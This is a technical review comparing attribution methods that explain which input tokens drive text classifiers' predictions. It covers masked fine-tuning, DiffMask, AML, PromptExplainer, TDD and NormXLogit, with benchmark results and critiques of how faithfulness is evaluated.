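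The third check is MaSF, a statistical test of the classifier's internal values. It first records the range of these values on validation texts with random masks. It then calculates p-values for how extreme the values are on test texts masked according to an explanation, and combines them into one p-value for the whole test set. This check matters because an explanation is used to mask specific words, while most of the 4,845 ways to mask four tokens out of 20 leave some of the important words in place.

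Only masked fine-tuning passed this test consistently. For a few datasets, including the synthetic task bAbI-2, fully masked texts still counted as unfamiliar. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the test, since the validation data contained few texts with every token masked. They also acknowledge that no such test can prove that an input is familiar, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

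### Which attribution scores did best?

Such a classifier doesn't need retraining for the deletion test. Madsen and colleagues masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, recomputed the scores on the masked text, masked another 10%, and continued until every token was masked. Recomputing the scores helps when a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", because the second word becomes important once the first is masked.

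The table gives the area between each method's accuracy curve and the curve for a random order. Higher values are better, and a negative value means the method did worse than a random order. The unsigned versions use only the size of each score.

| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
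| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out with masks, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out with masks, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Beam search optimizes the test directly. It builds a masking order one token at a time, trying every remaining token at each step and keeping the ten most damaging orders so far. Beam search took about 21 hours on the bAbI-2 test set, compared with 39 minutes for leave-one-out, and was too slow for long texts such as the IMDB reviews.

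Keeping the sign made a larger difference than the choice between leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients. A signed method masks the words that support a class and leaves the ones that oppose it, so it can push accuracy below chance. An unsigned method doesn't distinguish between the two, so it could do this only by accident. Madsen and colleagues leave readers to decide whether the comparison is fair.

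Their conclusion that masking-based methods are consistently the most faithful is too strong for bAbI-2, where signed Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out performed equally well. On SST-2, masking-based methods have a large lead, but masked fine-tuning only brings masked inputs into the training distribution. It does not remove the advantage that Pham and colleagues found for methods that alter the text in the same way as the test.

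Integrated Gradients did far better here than in You and colleagues' tests of BERT. Madsen and colleagues suspect that a classifier used to missing words also has better-behaved gradients. In their comparison on SST-2, Integrated Gradients without signs scored 45% of the theoretical maximum, against 33% in an earlier test that used repeated retraining. But the two tests used different classifiers, and the retraining test leaks information about the correct label. They did not directly compare masked fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider their test invalid for ordinarily fine-tuned classifiers. It is therefore plausible but unproven that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful.

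### A different classifier

The explanation applies only to the retrained classifier. Developers who plan ahead can deploy the version with masked fine-tuning, and since it is equally accurate, they have little reason not to. But a company that already uses a classifier, or rents one from a supplier, can't learn anything certain about it from the retrained version, because two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons.

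There is reason to expect such differences. Suppose that "stepping" and "stone" always occur together in the training texts. An ordinary classifier can rely on "stepping" alone without losing any accuracy on those texts. Masked fine-tuning often hides one of the two words, so a classifier trained this way has to learn to use both. This may well make it a better classifier, but we cannot tell from its attribution scores that the ordinary classifier ignored "stone".

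Masked training also has a less obvious consequence, which follows from the way it assigns labels. Many different texts look the same once a word is hidden. If 60% of the training reviews that fit "a [MASK] film" are positive, the output that minimizes the training error is 0.6. For an ideal classifier, in general,

f(x with xᵢ masked) = Σᵥ P(v | the other words) · f(x with v in place of xᵢ)

where P is the probability of each word in the task's own texts. This is the average used in OLM and input marginalization, except that the classifier has learned it and computes it in one run instead of hundreds. The weakness of those methods with predictable words, such as "hot" in "hot air balloons", then comes back, although masking the whole phrase now costs no more than masking one word.

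Real classifiers only approximate this ideal. But the low score for "hot" would be correct in one sense, since this classifier can classify the text without the word. The score would not show whether the classifier uses the word when it is present.

### Learning which words to mask

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, call the confusion of these two things hindsight bias. They trained a small network to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the fewest digits that preserve the answer "yes" returns a single 8. Yet the network got more than 99% of test cases right, so it must have counted all the 8s and 1s.

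The single 8 would get a perfect result for sufficiency but can do badly on comprehensiveness. In a list with four 8s and two 1s, removing one 8 leaves three 8s against two 1s, so the answer stays the same and comprehensiveness is near zero.

De Cao and colleagues' own method, DiffMask, trains a second network to choose the masks. This network reads the internal representations of the classifier up to a certain layer and decides for each token whether to keep it. Masked tokens are overwritten with a vector b, learned at the same time:

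x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b

where zᵢ is 1 for a token that stays and 0 for one that goes. The classifier's weights do not change. Training minimizes the number of tokens kept, on condition that the output for the masked text stays within a set distance of the original output.

Because the second network must base its decision on an early layer, it can discard a token only if that layer already shows that the token is unnecessary. In the digit task, nothing in the first layer shows which digits the question is about, so DiffMask keeps them all. One layer later, it keeps exactly the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues worked out the correct attribution for that layer by inspecting the network. DiffMask's scores matched it almost perfectly, with a divergence of 0.00, compared with 0.27 for both Integrated Gradients and an exact search for the smallest sufficient set. This is good evidence because the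 correct attribution was known, but it comes from a tiny network and a task that humans can solve by counting.

Hase and colleagues argue that the example doesn't count against searching. If the best solution to an optimization problem is unsatisfactory, they say, the problem was badly stated, and a better or worse search won't fix it. Anyone who wants to find the tokens a model "uses" should formally define what "uses" means and then search for tokens that fit the definition. This seems right, but it concedes the main point, that sufficiency alone is a bad definition.

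DiffMask also leaves open the question of unfamiliar inputs. The vector b is better adapted to the classifier than a vector of zeros, but the classifier was not trained on inputs that contain b.

### Training for the test

Attributive Masking Learning (AML), by Barkan, Toib and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning*, adds the missing half of the definition. A second network gives each token a score aᵢ between 0 and 1, and the method builds two damaged versions of the text. The first mixes each token's embedding with that of the mask symbol, m:

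x′ᵢ = aᵢxᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)m

The second, x″, swaps the roles of aᵢ and 1 − aᵢ, so it hides the high-scored tokens instead. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

- The first is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output for x′ and its original output. It is small when the high-scored tokens are enough to reproduce the output.
- The second is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the original class for x″. If the review "No reason to watch it." still gets 0.88 for negative without its high-scored tokens, this term is 2.12. If the probability falls to 0.20, the term is 0.22.
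- The third is the average of −log(1 − aᵢ) over the tokens, which keeps most scores low.

The first two terms are closely related to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, as Barkan and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier stays fixed while the second network learns from about 1,000 texts. The second network can then score a new text in a single run. Its training can optionally continue on the one text that needs explaining.

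These are some of the results for RoBERTa. DecompX splits each token's representation into contributions from the input tokens and carries those contributions through the layers.

| Method | Sufficiency, SST-2 (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 (higher is better) | Sufficiency, IMDB | Comprehensiveness, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML with training on each text | 0.006 | 0.576 | −0.017 | 0.787 |
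| AML without it | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.057 | 0.518 |
| DecompX | 0.086 | 0.393 | −0.016 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.116 | 0.360 | 0.037 | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.050 | 0.356 | 0.121 | 0.044 |

Barkan and colleagues regard AML as the new state of the art, and on these measures it usually is. The same was true with two larger models, the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. But the comparison favored AML. Barkan and colleagues tuned the weights of the three terms separately for every combination of dataset and measure. During the extra training on a text, they also kept whichever set of scores did best on the measure in question. Without that step, AML was worse than Integrated Gradients on SST-2. Choosing scores by measure also means that the same review can get different heat-maps for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and a user who wants to know why the review was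 classified as negative has no reason to prefer either.

A high result still means that the classifier gives nearly the same output when given mainly the selected words, and a very different one without them, however the method found them. Optimizing is the sensible way for a user to find out which few words would be enough.

These words may not have produced the original output. AML's second network receives the classifier's output along with the text, so it can pick any words that drive the classifier towards that class once the rest is hidden. Barkan and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa, the kind of classifier for which Hase and colleagues found extreme outputs easiest to produce. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, even random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons because it optimized the measure, although it involves no theory of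 explanation. For BoolQ, local search's lead over LIME on comprehensiveness shrank from 20.8 points to 11.6 after Counterfactual Training. This suggests part of the lead came from exploiting strange inputs, though on SNLI the lead grew.

Partial masks add another difficulty, because a token with a score of 0.3 is still partly visible. De Cao and colleagues treat any value above zero as a leak of information, and designed DiffMask so that its masks could reach exactly zero. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can leak. They trained a mask-finding network for a classifier that assigns DNA sequences to one of four broad groups of organisms. The classifier's accuracy was 99.05% on whole sequences and 98.39% with partial masks, but it fell to 76.42% when they rounded every mask value to 0 or 1, although about two-thirds of the tokens were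 still fully visible. High accuracy with partial masks therefore doesn't prove that the masks hide only irrelevant segments.

Either the faint tokens carried information, or the classifier could not handle tokens set to zero, which were absent from its training. Berman and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by cutting out the visible stretches and classifying each one separately. Accuracy was then 69.98%, but short stretches also contain less evidence than a whole sequence. Masked fine-tuning of the DNA classifier would have made it easier to tell the two explanations apart. For AML, it would be informative to choose the scores with one measure and evaluate them with another, using a classifier trained to handle missing words.

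## How can the head of a prompt-based classifier be read as an explanation?

A prompt-based classifier can be explained with less computation than the methods described so far, which either change the text or trace the output back through the network. Its language-model head can turn the final vector of any token into scores for vocabulary words, some of which stand for classes. PromptExplainer, by Feng and colleagues, uses the class words' scores at each input token as attribution scores. It runs the classifier once, needs no gradients and takes only a few lines of code.

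### Four equations

Take the prompt "It was [MASK]. I really enjoyed the movie last night". To classify it, the head scores the label words at [MASK] and nowhere else. PromptExplainer does the same at every position. Let H be a table of final vectors, with one row for each of the n tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Apply the head to each row: S = head(H). The table S has n rows and one column for every word in the vocabulary.
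2. Keep only the label words, and let the verbalizer combine them into one score per class: D = verbalizer(S). With p classes, D has p columns.
3. Apply softmax across the classes in each row: P = softmax(D).
4. Read off the column for the class in question: aᵢ = P[i, c], the attribution score of token i for class c.

These steps give the classifier's own output when applied to the row for [MASK]. When applied to any other token's row, they give the class probabilities the classifier would output if it used that row instead.

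Suppose, with invented figures, that the head gives "great" a score of 4.0 and "terrible" a score of 1.0 at the position of "enjoyed". At "movie", the scores are 2.0 and 1.8. The attribution scores for the positive class are then

a(enjoyed) = exp(4.0) / (exp(4.0) + exp(1.0)) ≈ 0.95

a(movie) = exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.8)) ≈ 0.55

Feng and colleagues often describe the head's output as probabilities, but the third step has to use its raw scores. If the head gave "great" a probability of 0.001 and "terrible" 0.0001, softmax over those two numbers would return 0.5002 for "great", and nearly every token would look neutral.

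A neutral token scores about 1/p, where p is the number of classes. That is 0.5 for two classes and 0.07 for the fourteen topics of DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries. A heat-map of the raw scores would therefore shade every token in a review, including the commas. Subtracting 1/p from each score brings neutral tokens close to zero without changing the order of the tokens. The adjusted scores can be negative, and they add up to zero across the classes, as Harbecke and Alt's axiom requires.

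Even then, the neutral point is only approximate. "Great" is a more common word than "terrible", so the head might give it a logit that is, say, 0.5 higher at most positions. A token with no bearing on the class would then score 0.62.

### What the head returns for a visible word

Pretraining trains the head to predict masked words, so its output may not be meaningful for visible ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by applying RoBERTa's head to every token after every layer, using the sentence "I really enjoy this movie" and the template "It was [MASK]." In the intermediate layers, [MASK] decoded to words such as "superb" and "fun", and "movie" decoded to "comic" and "film". In the last layer, each visible token decoded to itself. They conclude that the head decodes masked and visible tokens in the same way, and that the probability left over for other words represents the token's contribution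 to those words.

Reading intermediate layers like this is called the logit lens. If h is a token's vector after some layer and W is the matrix that the head uses to score the vocabulary, the lens computes W · h and applies softmax. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) traces the idea to a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who found that the readings for GPT-2 converge fairly steadily on the final output. The paper also found that the readings favour some vocabulary words over others until the very end of the network. The usual remedy, which *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes, is a "tuned lens", a small learned transformation for each layer that converts its vectors into the form the head takes as input.

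Recent work is cautious about what such readings prove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens correlational rather than causal. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, applies it only to the last ten layers and treats the results only as a sign that information can be decoded.

PromptExplainer applies the head to the last layer, which the head was trained on, so it avoids the mismatch between layers. But there may be a similar mismatch between positions. Feng and colleagues argue that masked and visible tokens share one space because they pass through the same attention layers. *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (2023) found that models pretrained with masked language modeling use some dimensions only for [MASK], and that this effect grows in deeper layers. If part of the difference between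 "great" and "terrible" lies in those dimensions, the head can detect that part at [MASK] but not at a visible token such as "enjoyed".

Unsurprisingly, visible tokens also decode to themselves. BERT's pretraining left unchanged some of the tokens the model had to predict, so for 1.5% of all tokens the correct answer was already in the input. RoBERTa's training largely used the same procedure. Feng and colleagues compare the task to "an exam with known answers".

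The head has learned to estimate which word belongs at each position. At [MASK], this is the estimate the classifier needs. At "enjoyed", the head compares "I really great the movie" with "I really terrible the movie", neither of which is grammatical. The score of 0.95 means that "great" is less unlikely there than "terrible", although both are very unlikely.

A word's attribution score can be misleading when the word is also a label word. Consider the invented review "It takes a great deal of patience to sit through this." In the last layer, "great" decodes to itself, so the head's score for "great" at that position must be far above its score for "terrible". If those scores were 15 and 2, the word would get an attribution score of 0.999998 for the positive class. It would get about the same score whether the classifier misread the phrase as praise or understood it correctly. A verbalizer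 with dozens of label words per class makes it more common for a label word to appear in the text, although each word may then count for less.

### Off the path to the prediction

A more basic problem is that the prediction does not depend on these readings. The classifier uses only the final vector at [MASK], which the last layer computes from the previous layer's vectors. The final vectors of "enjoyed" and "movie" therefore have no effect on the prediction.

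Replacing the final vector of "enjoyed" with that of "movie" lowers PromptExplainer's score for "enjoyed" from 0.95 to 0.55 but does not change the predicted class probability. The gradient of the output with respect to the final vector of "enjoyed" is exactly zero. PromptExplainer also violates implementation invariance, because a network that swapped the final vectors of two words as its last operation would compute the same function, but the two words would exchange scores.

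Feng and colleagues argue that the token at a position mainly determines the distribution there. Even if that is true, it only links "enjoyed" to the reading at "enjoyed". The explanation also needs a link from "enjoyed" to the output at [MASK], and the four equations contain no term for that link, such as the attention from [MASK] to each token. The scores may therefore show which tokens resemble the label words, whether or not the classifier uses those tokens. The weight-randomization test probably wouldn't reveal this, because random weights would change the readings as well as the prediction.

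A token's final vector does not necessarily show how much the token influenced the prediction at [MASK]. In the classifier that relies on "Spielberg", the attention layers could carry the name's effect to [MASK] even if the final vector at "Spielberg" decodes to "Spielberg" and favours neither label word. The vector at "movie" may pick up information from "enjoyed" beside it, and would then favour "great" even if no information passed from "movie" to [MASK].

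Arbitrary label words would probably make the head even harder to read as an explanation. Zhou and colleagues' automatic search chose "ragged" and "soldiers" for a sentiment task. If a developer fine-tunes a classifier with these words, the training error comes only from [MASK], so nothing directly requires the head to use "soldiers" for a sentiment at other positions.

### What supports the method

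The best reply is that the final vectors are closely related to vectors the classifier does use. In the last layer, [MASK] attends to the previous layer's vector for "enjoyed". The final vector for "enjoyed" is that vector plus one more update, because residual connections carry it past the layer. The layer computes the updates at both positions with the same weights and from the same context. If the previous layer's vector already points towards "great", both the head's reading of the final vector and the information available to [MASK] are likely to reflect that.

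Experiments also support the reply. In perturbation tests on four datasets, covered in the next section, PromptExplainer's rankings usually did better than those from attention, gradients or relevance propagation. Scores unrelated to the classifier's behaviour could not have done this.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that when a test uses the size of each score to decide how much of a token to keep, a method can do better simply because more of the input survives. PromptExplainer would be hard to judge in such a test, because even neutral tokens score 0.5 when there are two classes. This flaw matters less in the tests by Feng and colleagues, who added or removed fixed shares of the tokens by rank, so every method kept the same number.

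Their tests have a different weakness: a ranking based on a dictionary of words similar to "great" and "terrible" might also do well, without using any information from the classifier. This is because, in most reviews, the words that resemble "great" are also the words that a good classifier uses. The tests support the claim that the classifier usually uses the words that resemble "great" or "terrible", but a developer looking for a fault such as reliance on "Spielberg" needs to know about the exceptions.

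Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the head's scores also reflect grammar and position, which can distort the link between a token and a class. On AG's News, a dataset of news articles, PromptExplainer came second on both of their measures with one label word per class, and first with 10 or 30. They suggest that a larger set of label words includes more parts of speech, so grammatical preferences tend to cancel out.

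They also claim that PromptExplainer improves with more label words, which is only partly true. In the test that restores the highest-scored tokens first, the probability of the correct class was 69.6% with one label word, 76.2% with ten and 64.8% with thirty. The other methods also did worse with thirty words than with ten, presumably because changing the verbalizer changes the classifier too. PromptExplainer did improve steadily relative to its best competitor, from 1.1 points behind with one word to 1.7 points ahead with ten and 2.3 points ahead with thirty.

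The head can also be used in a way that avoids the objection. The final vector at [MASK] is a sum of contributions from the layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes direct logit attribution, which uses this fact to isolate what a single layer or attention head adds to the final score of a word. An attention layer's output is itself a sum over tokens, so it can be divided further. Leaving out normalization and some fixed weights, the last attention layer gives token i the share

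pᵢ · xᵢ · (w_great − w_terrible)

where pᵢ is the attention from [MASK] to the token, xᵢ is the token's vector from the previous layer, and the two w vectors belong to the label words. Unlike PromptExplainer's scores, these shares describe information that reaches [MASK]. They cover only one layer, however. Methods such as DecompX carry a similar division through the whole network, with more computation and with rules written for a particular architecture.

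### Models that predict the next word

PromptExplainer does not work directly for generative models because their head predicts the next token. At "enjoyed", it would compare "great" and "terrible" as continuations of "I really enjoyed". *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to these models in a method called Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD).

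TDD explains why a model prefers a target word t to an alternative word u. The forward version reads the head at every position of the prompt and computes

rᵢ = pᵢ(t) − pᵢ(u)

where pᵢ is the distribution over next words after token i. The score of a token is the change it brings:

aᵢ = rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁

and the first token simply gets r₁. The backward version uses the same subtraction but starts from the end of the prompt. It runs the model on the last token alone, then on the last two, and so on, and always reads the head at the final position. A third version, called bidirectional, adds the two scores together.

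Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prompt "This design is quite novel and fantastic. I really", which the model continues with "like" rather than "hate". The figures in this table are invented:

| Token | Forward: text up to this token | Forward score | Backward: text from this token on | Backward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six words before "fantastic" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
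| fantastic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| . | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| I | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| really | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The forward version gives "fantastic" no credit, because neither "like" nor "hate" is a probable next word after it. "Really" gets most of the credit because it makes a verb likely. The backward version always measures the prediction for the word after "I really", so "fantastic" gets credit when it is added to the text. Each set of scores adds up to 0.20, the model's actual preference for "like".

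The objection to PromptExplainer applies to the forward version, which reads final vectors at earlier positions that are never used at the last position. But because later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, each reading pᵢ is exactly what the model would return if the prompt stopped at token i. The forward version therefore correctly measures how the output changes as the prompt grows, although the position being predicted moves with each added token.

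The objection doesn't apply to the backward version, because all its readings come from the position that makes the prediction. This version is a deletion method that removes words from the front of the prompt. It takes one run per token, while the forward version needs only one run in total. It also feeds the model fragments such as "fantastic. I really", and its results depend on a fixed order. If a review calls a film "dull and tedious", the method deletes "dull" first, so "tedious" may get most of the credit. A Shapley value would average over all orders.

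Feng and colleagues tested TDD on eleven sets of grammatical contrasts. In one set, the model must continue "Amanda was respected by some" with "waitresses" rather than "picture". They replaced tokens with a space and measured the probability of the target word relative to the alternative, where 50% means no preference. In one test they restored the tokens TDD scored highest first, and in the other they removed those tokens first.

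| Method | GPT-2 large, restoring (higher is better) | GPT-2 large, removing (lower is better) | Llama 2 7B, restoring | Llama 2 7B, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 64.1 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 60.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 63.7 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 64.7 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 57.2 |
| TDD, forward | 67.3 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 52.7 |
| TDD, backward | 70.5 | 54.2 | 63.7 | 53.2 |
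| TDD, bidirectional | 70.0 | 55.2 | 65.5 | 52.0 |

Contrastive gradient times input explains the difference between the two words' scores. All three versions of TDD beat it on these models and on three others. The forward version's lead is informative because that version doesn't delete anything. The backward version's lead is harder to interpret because it removes words, as the tests do, and the comparison includes no other deletion method, such as plain leave-one-out, which might have done just as well.

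In another experiment, close to prompt-based classification, Feng and colleagues gave GPT-2 large the SST-2 reviews followed by "It was", with many label words for each class. The bidirectional version scored 63.3 when restoring words and 49.7 when removing them, while contrastive gradient times input scored 56.3 and 56.5. A random order should score about the same on both, so the gradients seem to have been no better than chance on this task, and outperforming them shows little.

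They also used the bidirectional scores to edit prompts. They took 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and blanked out the 15% of tokens that scored highest for a list of toxic words. The average toxicity of GPT-2's continuations fell from 0.49 to 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the better of two gradient methods. This suggests that the selected tokens influenced the output, although offensive words in a prompt are easy to find.

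### Reading the classification layer

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, extended the approach to fine-tuned classifiers. They apply the classification layer to the final vector of every token and multiply the result by the length of the token's embedding:

aᵢ = ‖xᵢ‖ · zᵢ(c)

Here ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of the token's embedding before the first layer, and zᵢ(c) is the classification layer's raw score for class c, computed from the token's final vector. The formula includes the length because rarer, more informative words tend to have longer embeddings.

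The objection is stronger here. BERT's prediction comes from the front token and Llama 2's from the last token, so the other final vectors are again not used in the prediction. Pretraining trained the language-model head on words throughout the text, but fine-tuning trains the classification layer only on the one vector it normally receives. Abbasi and colleagues argue that the front token ends up resembling the tokens that matter most, because it draws on them, and that final vectors mostly preserve the identity of their own tokens. This makes a useful reading plausible, but the argument still rests on resemblance. An earlier version of the paper (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) related importance to how far a token's representation "can resemble the model's final prediction".

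NormXLogit's ranking can also reverse when the same constant is added to every class score, even though this leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. PromptExplainer's softmax avoids this problem. Suppose one token has an embedding of length 1.0 and a class score of 1.0, and another has a length of 1.5 and a class score of 0.5. Their attribution scores are 1.0 and 0.75. If the classification layer adds 1 to all its outputs, the attribution scores become 2.0 and 2.25, so the second token now ranks first.

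Abbasi and colleagues tested the method with BERT, DeBERTa and Llama 2, averaging over different proportions of perturbed tokens. These are some of the results, including those for each half of the formula alone. MNLI is a natural language inference dataset.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, Llama 2 on SST-2 (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, BERT on SST-2 | Comprehensiveness, BERT on MNLI | Sufficiency, BERT on MNLI (lower is better) |
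|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.256 | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.362 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.220 | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.221 |
| DecompX | n/a | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.157 |
| Embedding length alone | 0.299 | 0.311 | 0.393 | 0.389 |
| Classification layer alone | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.566 | 0.373 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.381 |

NormXLogit beats Integrated Gradients on comprehensiveness in all three cases shown. But Abbasi and colleagues put the gradient methods at a disadvantage by discarding the signs of those methods' scores while keeping the signs of NormXLogit's. In Madsen and colleagues' tests, keeping the sign greatly improved Integrated Gradients. Abbasi and colleagues also omitted leave-one-out from the comparison on the grounds that gradient methods are more faithful, but Madsen and colleagues' results do not support that claim.

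For Llama 2 on SST-2, embedding length alone beat Integrated Gradients. A word's embedding has the same length in every review and for both classes, so its length cannot explain a particular prediction. A test that embedding length can do well on partly rewards removing rare words.

On sufficiency, NormXLogit did slightly worse than a random order on MNLI for both BERT and Llama 2. Abbasi and colleagues explain that their method finds words that matter in context but lose their effect without it. This may be right, but the scores could also reflect class information spread across the whole sentence. A token could then score high because of its neighbours and carry little evidence on its own. On the same task, DecompX, which traces contributions to the prediction, did far better on sufficiency but only slightly better on comprehensiveness. NormXLogit's clearest advantage is speed. On texts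 of 512 tokens, it took 0.36 seconds, compared with 1.79 for Integrated Gradients and 2.36 for DecompX.

In their last experiment, Abbasi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentences in which one known word decides a grammatical choice. In "The sister of doctors writes", for example, "sister" requires "writes" instead of "write". They masked the verb and applied the language-model head to the other words, layer by layer. Readings for the correct verb identified the deciding word fairly well. Readings for the word "plural" did better than every other method they tried, although "plural" would not sensibly fill the gap. They attribute this to the task, since all the sentences depended on grammatical number. These readings evidently located the words that encode number, which is useful to know about a model, but they did so using a word that the model was not going to predict.

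## How do these explanations compare on benchmark datasets?

PromptExplainer's scores come from vectors that the prediction does not use, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. Feng and colleagues compared it with five other methods on four datasets, using two classifiers and two measures, and PromptExplainer came first in all 16 comparisons. But the two measures overlap a good deal, and they left out Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values. In studies that include these methods, the rankings have changed with the classifier.

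### PromptExplainer's results

Besides AG's News, DBpedia and IMDB, the experiments used a Yahoo dataset of questions on ten topics. The test sets contain between 7,600 and 70,000 texts. Feng and colleagues trained the main classifier, the large version of RoBERTa, on only five labelled texts per class. Each text followed a template, such as "A [MASK] news:" for AG's News and "It was [MASK]." for IMDB. The verbalizer added label words from outside sources.

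The activation test is much the same as Ali and colleagues' test. It restores the real tokens, highest-scored first and in steps of 10%, to a text of unknown-word tokens. These are the average probabilities of the correct class in percent, where higher is better:

| Method | AG's News | DBpedia | Yahoo | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptExplainer | 76.5 | 82.6 | 46.0 | 87.8 |
| Last-layer attention | 71.5 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 84.9 |
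| Attention rollout | 63.0 | 65.8 | 35.1 | 77.1 |
| Gradient times input | 69.3 | 70.7 | 37.6 | 78.1 |
| Chefer and colleagues, gradient version | 72.6 | 79.9 | 43.7 | 86.0 |
| Relevance propagation | 71.2 | 78.6 | 43.3 | 87.6 |

PromptExplainer's lead over the next best method ranges from 3.9 points on AG's News to 0.2 points on IMDB. Among the other methods, last-layer attention averages the attention weights between [MASK] and each token, and relevance propagation uses Ali and colleagues' rules.

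The pruning test begins with the whole text and overwrites the lowest-scored tokens first, again in steps of 10%. It measures the squared difference between the new output and the original one, so lower is better:

| Method | AG's News | DBpedia | Yahoo | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptExplainer | 0.231 | 0.242 | 0.500 | 0.143 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.265 | 0.308 | 0.536 | 0.167 |
| Attention rollout | 0.415 | 0.468 | 0.684 | 0.192 |
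| Gradient times input | 0.274 | 0.298 | 0.553 | 0.251 |
| Chefer and colleagues, gradient version | 0.260 | 0.277 | 0.509 | 0.152 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.253 | 0.290 | 0.542 | 0.181 |

The scale of these errors is unclear. Yahoo has ten classes, so the average squared difference between two sets of class probabilities cannot exceed 0.2, yet every Yahoo result is at least 0.5. The figures must be sums over the classes or differences between raw scores, so comparisons are safest within a column.

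With the large version of BERT, PromptExplainer again had the lowest pruning error on every dataset. The activation results were as follows:

| Method | AG's News | DBpedia | Yahoo | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptExplainer | 65.1 | 79.2 | 38.6 | 74.4 |
| Last-layer attention | 59.7 | 75.5 | 36.4 | 67.6 |
| Attention rollout | 50.0 | 66.2 | 28.2 | 64.1 |
| Gradient times input | 51.8 | 61.6 | 28.0 | 59.9 |
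| Chefer and colleagues, gradient version | 63.4 | 76.1 | 37.2 | 72.4 |
| Relevance propagation | 58.3 | 73.4 | 32.0 | 68.6 |

The ranking of the other methods is less stable. Relevance propagation beat last-layer attention on three of the four datasets with RoBERTa, but lost to it on three of the four with BERT.

Feng and colleagues also tried four templates on AG's News, and PromptExplainer's activation result stayed between 75.8 and 76.6. They didn't report results for the other methods with the new templates, so the test doesn't show whether PromptExplainer keeps its lead. It also doesn't show whether the same words score highly under each template, which would matter more to a user.

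### What the two tests have in common

The activation and pruning tests run the classifier on the same damaged texts. Both fill gaps with the unknown-word token, so restoring the top 30% of the tokens leaves the same text as overwriting the bottom 70%. One test measures the probability of the correct class, and the other measures the distance from the original output. The second table is therefore weaker confirmation of the first than it appears.

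Both tests are closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness, because neither removes the highest-scored tokens while keeping the rest, as the deletion test does. If a review uses five different words to condemn a film, a ranking that starts with any one of them can do well, even if the classifier would have predicted the same label without that word.

The tables also lack a random-ranking baseline, so they don't show how much of each result comes from the ranking. Feng and colleagues don't explain why they left out leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients, although they discuss both kinds of method as related work. In You and colleagues' tests on SST, leave-one-out did about as well as relevance propagation. PromptExplainer outperformed five specific methods, which is a narrower result than the claimed improvement over the state of the art.

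The activation test may also favour words that resemble the class name. For example, the DBpedia entry "Ivan Parker is an American Southern Gospel singer" belongs to the class "artist". If the test restores only "singer", next to the template "[ Topic : [MASK] ]", the head can fill the gap correctly just because pretraining has linked singers with artists.

In two other examples, the class is "company" and the entry contains that word. If "company" is one of the label words, it gets a high score almost automatically, as "great" does in the invented review about patience.

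The test result still stands, because "singer" raises the probability of "artist" when it stands alone, so the classifier can use it. But Feng and colleagues note that RoBERTa also recognizes Ivan Parker as an artist, and the name might have been enough in the full text. The published comparison lacks a simple control, which would rank the tokens by how similar their embeddings are to those of the label words. If that ranking did as well as PromptExplainer, the vectors from the classifier's last layer would be adding nothing.

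The template is another possible source of bias. Feng and colleagues observe that most of the other methods often highlight template words instead of the text. They do not say whether the tests ranked the template's tokens along with the text's. If so, the effect could be large for short texts. The template adds four tokens besides [MASK] to the Ivan Parker entry, which has only about twelve, so a method that ranked the template first would use its first two or three steps to restore words such as "Topic". In a film review of several hundred words, the effect would be negligible.

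PromptExplainer's leads with RoBERTa fit this explanation, since the smallest is on IMDB, which has the longest texts. With BERT, however, its lead on IMDB is 2.0 points, larger than on AG's News or Yahoo. The leads therefore don't show whether the template had an effect.

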